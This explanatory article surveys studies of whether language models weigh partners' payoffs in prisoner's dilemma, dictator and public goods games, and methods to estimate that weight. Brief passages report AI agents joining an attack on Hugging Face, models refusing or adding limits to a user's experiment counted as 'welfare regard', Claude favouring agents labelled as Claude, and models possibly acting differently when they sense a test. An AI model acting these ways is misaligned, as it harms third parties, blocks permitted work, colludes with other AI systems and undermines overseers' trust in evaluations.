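Researchers have made this kind of mistake with language models. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with that of selfish players who know the last possible round and so defect throughout. The models cooperated about 90% of the time. The second version withdraws the comparison because the prompts never told the models when the game could end, so selfish players might have cooperated too.

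### Estimating the weight from recorded play

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to agents that may care about each other. In a group of n agents, each one maximises

own reward + λ/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards.

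With two agents, λ is the same as α. The observer sees only situations and actions, and has to estimate both λ and the rewards.

A cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may want the colleague to succeed, or may just like passing ingredients. Villin and Dimitrakakis separate these motives by observing the same agent with different partners. The cook's liking for passing ingredients stays the same with every colleague, but the effect of concern depends on what each colleague wants. They prove that if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, its behaviour determines λ exactly and its rewards up to a constant.

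The proof assumes that agents know each other's rewards, that an agent's λ is the same towards everyone, and that the agents play an equilibrium in which better actions are more likely. The researchers' preferred method for real data relaxes the last assumption. It first estimates how each agent tends to act in each situation, then searches for rewards and values of λ that would make those tendencies nearly optimal.

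They tested the method on simulated agents. An error of 1 in the table is what random guessing would produce.

| Test | Error in λ, one group observed | Error in λ, several groups observed |
|---|---|---|
| Random three-player games | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Simulated kitchen, two of three chefs at a time | 0.076 | 0.008 |

These errors are squared, which makes them look smaller than they are. In the random games λ could range from −5 to 5, so an error of 0.024 means that a typical estimate was off by roughly 0.5, which is more than the 1/3 that separates a selfish agent from a helpful one in the donation game.

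The chefs were all selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the chefs' behaviour to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. When they had observed several groups, the partners they designed to be kinder did help the chefs more. A rival method, which did not separate the chefs' tastes from their spite, produced supposedly kind partners that gave the chefs no extra benefit and sometimes harmed them.

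The simulated agents followed the reward model that the method assumes, so these results don't show how accurate the method would be for people or language models. The method counts future rewards, but it can account for a partner's retaliation only if the description of each situation includes earlier moves. If the description leaves them out, helping in the donation game seems to have no effect on the future, and the method will again infer a weight of at least 1/3 from selfish cooperation.

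### Shortening the game or announcing its end

Changing how long a game is likely to last is the most direct way to separate foresight from concern for the partner. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against programs such as Tit for Tat. They told the models the chance that the game would end after each round and asked them to maximise their total score. They used Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), under which a selfish player should cooperate with a Grim partner only if another round is at least 50% likely.

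| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed when the horizon became too short to reward it, as expected of a selfish agent that plans ahead. GPT-4o mini's cooperation did not collapse, which would fit a large, constant α, but would equally fit a program that cooperates by default and ignores the stated horizon.

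In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out by the third of five phases, while Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. Their earnings were much closer, at 2.17 points per move for GPT-4o mini and 2.21 for Gemini. The reproduction rule squared each strategy's advantage over the average, so the difference in survival exaggerates how much GPT-4o mini lost by cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

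A known last round is a sharper test. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on many games, including the prisoner's dilemma and contributions to a shared good. In most games, the prompt specified ten rounds. The next table compares three of the models in the cooperation games.

| Model | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates in round 10 | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
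|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 99% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaves like the far-sighted selfish agent in the earlier ten-round example, cooperating while it can still influence its partner and then stopping. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but grants that Claude may simply not apply backward reasoning to these choices. The last two columns show that Claude nearly always copies its partner's last move, so another possibility is that it cooperated in round 10 with whichever partners had cooperated in round 9. Tit for Tat, which has no preferences, would do the same.

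In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners that used either a generous or an extortionate strategy. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Defecting on a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5 and left the partner with 2 instead of 5. If Claude's choice was a deliberate sacrifice, it implies an α of at least 2/3, since 5 + 5α must be at least 7 + 2α. The sacrifice was only 2 points, though, compared with about 100 points from 20 rounds of mutual cooperation.

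Gemini 3's last move depended on what the researchers had told it about its partner. It always cooperated if the generous partner had a cooperative reputation, and less reliably if the reputation was competitive. A selfish player would have ignored the reputation and defected. Gemini's choices also differ from Affonso's result for the same family of models, so one experiment can't establish how a model generally behaves when it knows the game is about to end.

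De Melo and colleagues also checked whether models understood the payoffs, using a "harmony game" in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever its partner does. A selfish player and one concerned for its partner would both cooperate. The newer models did so every time, but the older models, such as GPT-4o, did so only about 60% of the time. The older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore weak evidence of either selfishness or concern.

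Other studies have varied the horizon. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares games of known length with games that continue at random. *SODE* (2026) tells models to take a long view, to test whether short-sightedness stops them from cooperating.

### Whether reasoning makes models less generous

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning, 100 times in each game. In each cell of the table, the version without reasoning comes first.

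| Models | Average share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% |

Reasoning lowered both giving and cooperation in every model family. But the reasoning versions still gave away more than a quarter of their money in the dictator game, where a selfish player gives nothing. Three of them hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. They may have reproduced the textbook answer to a famous problem, in which case the drop in cooperation overstates any loss of generosity.

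Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play a public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. Choosing between the two models is therefore a social dilemma, like choosing between concern and selfishness in the donation game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models contributed less and earned less in repeated public goods games where players could join a scheme that punished free riders.

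Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat. A selfish player with so little information had no clear reason to invest in its partners' goodwill, so these results do not show that foresight fails.

The pattern has not held in all later models, and more capable models are not generally greedier. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested, all of which can reason, cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The researchers warn that these models differ from the older ones in training and size as well as in reasoning. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

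### Changing the partner

A selfish planner should cooperate less if its partner changes every round, unless new partners know its reputation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested this with five small models over 100 rounds and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time in both conditions. Phi Mini did the opposite of what the prediction implies, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

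Qwen earned 300 points in each condition, compared with averages of 212 and 157 for people. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points, so its partners must also have cooperated in every round. An unconditional cooperator does very well with such partners, but with these payoffs it would have earned nothing from a permanent defector. Qwen's behaviour also didn't change with its prospects, which is a reason to doubt that it was planning but not evidence that it cared about its partners' payoffs.

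### Help that brings nothing back

In all these games both players can gain from cooperation. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what models do when another model needs something and has little to offer in return. The work came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its fellows programme. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions may benefit or harm others for their own sake. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. Five appear below, and the other two were variants of the coworker setting.

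| Role | Situation | What counted as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subordinate agent receives hostile comments on its code | Comforting it, or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker | Another agent can't run its jobs because the model's own jobs fill the queue | Pausing or cancelling some of those jobs |
| Peer | Another agent posts that it is stuck on a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
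| Researcher | A user asks for an experiment that might be bad for the model under study | Raising concerns, refusing, or adding protections |
| Monitor | One agent abuses another in a conversation under review | Intervening |

Averaged over the settings, Claude showed regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%, but the rates varied widely between settings. Grok almost never comforted anyone as a manager or peer, but it gave up its place in the queue more often than any other model. Claude, Gemini and GPT, taken together, comforted a subordinate 43% of the time and a struggling peer only 14%.

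The coworker setting is the closest to a donation game, because the model had just enough capacity to finish its own work before a deadline. A model gives up almost nothing by comforting a colleague, so even a tiny α would be enough to produce that behaviour. A high average across the settings is therefore compatible with a small α.

Cassel and colleagues varied the circumstances further for Claude:

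- **Cost:** As a monitor, Claude always intervened if this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and intervened less often as that number rose towards 200. This comes from the three test conversations, out of six, in which the cost made a difference.
- **Distress:** When Claude had to abandon its own task to help a peer, it stayed on the task if the peer expressed moderate distress or none, and nearly always helped if the distress was high.
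- **Label:** In a coworker setting about procurement, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when the researchers labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8. It gave them to Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when they labelled it as GPT-5.5.

A positive weight on the recipient's welfare would produce the first two results. But the losses from intervening fell on other conversations and not on Claude, so the intervention result doesn't show how much of its own success Claude would give up.

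The label result is harder to explain with a single weight, because the label didn't change what the recipient needed. A weight that depends on who the recipient seems to be would explain it, and so would greater trust in models of the same family. The result also conflicts with Villin and Dimitrakakis's assumption that an agent's λ is the same towards everyone. Their method compares an agent's behaviour across partners, so anyone using it could mistake such favouritism for something else.

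Cassel and colleagues call the welfare regard they measured "apparent" because a model may help for other reasons. It may generalise from training to be helpful, assume that everyone shares a goal, or avoid anything that resembles harm. They give an example from outside the laboratory, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some agents risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. This could be altruism, or it could be self-interest if the agents regarded the whole group as themselves.

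Cassel and colleagues didn't measure whether considering other agents' payoffs increased a model's own total. They mostly paired a model with one other agent, and they leave longer settings with more agents, where reciprocity and reputation could matter, to future work.

### Hiding moves and changing the partner's gain

The repeated-game experiments varied the horizon and the partner, but not whether the partner could see the model's move. It would be useful to vary this too, by telling the model before each round whether its partner will see what it does. Suppose the partner copies the moves it sees, helps after the ones it doesn't see, and has a 90% chance of meeting the model again. In the donation game, the model gives up 1 point to help. It gets back 2.7 points on average if the partner sees the help, but gains nothing if the partner doesn't, because the partner would help at their next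 meeting anyway. A selfish planner therefore helps only when its move will be seen, while an agent with an α of 1/2 helps in both cases.

An agent that helps out of habit would also help in both cases. To detect such an agent, the researcher can reduce the partner's gain from hidden help from 3 points to 1, while the agent still gives up 1 point to help.

| Agent | Visible, partner gains 3 | Hidden, partner gains 3 | Hidden, partner gains 1 |
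|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish planner | Helps | Defects | Defects |
| Concern with α = 1/2 | Helps | Helps | Defects |
| Habit of helping | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Varying the gain in smaller steps would also let the researcher estimate the weight α. An agent that starts to help when its partner gains 4 points behaves as if α were about 1/4. Repeating the test with other partners and labels would show whether the estimate stays the same.

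A model may still not believe that a move is hidden. It may act as if the researcher is watching, or respond to signs that it is in a test. Cassel and colleagues found that models mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but a model can respond to such signs without mentioning them. A model's explanations are also limited evidence of its motives, since Claude usually cited efficiency when it gave resources to an agent labelled as Claude. At most, these tests could show that a model acts as if it gives its partner's payoff a certain weight under certain conditions, which is enough to predict how it will treat a partner under those conditions.
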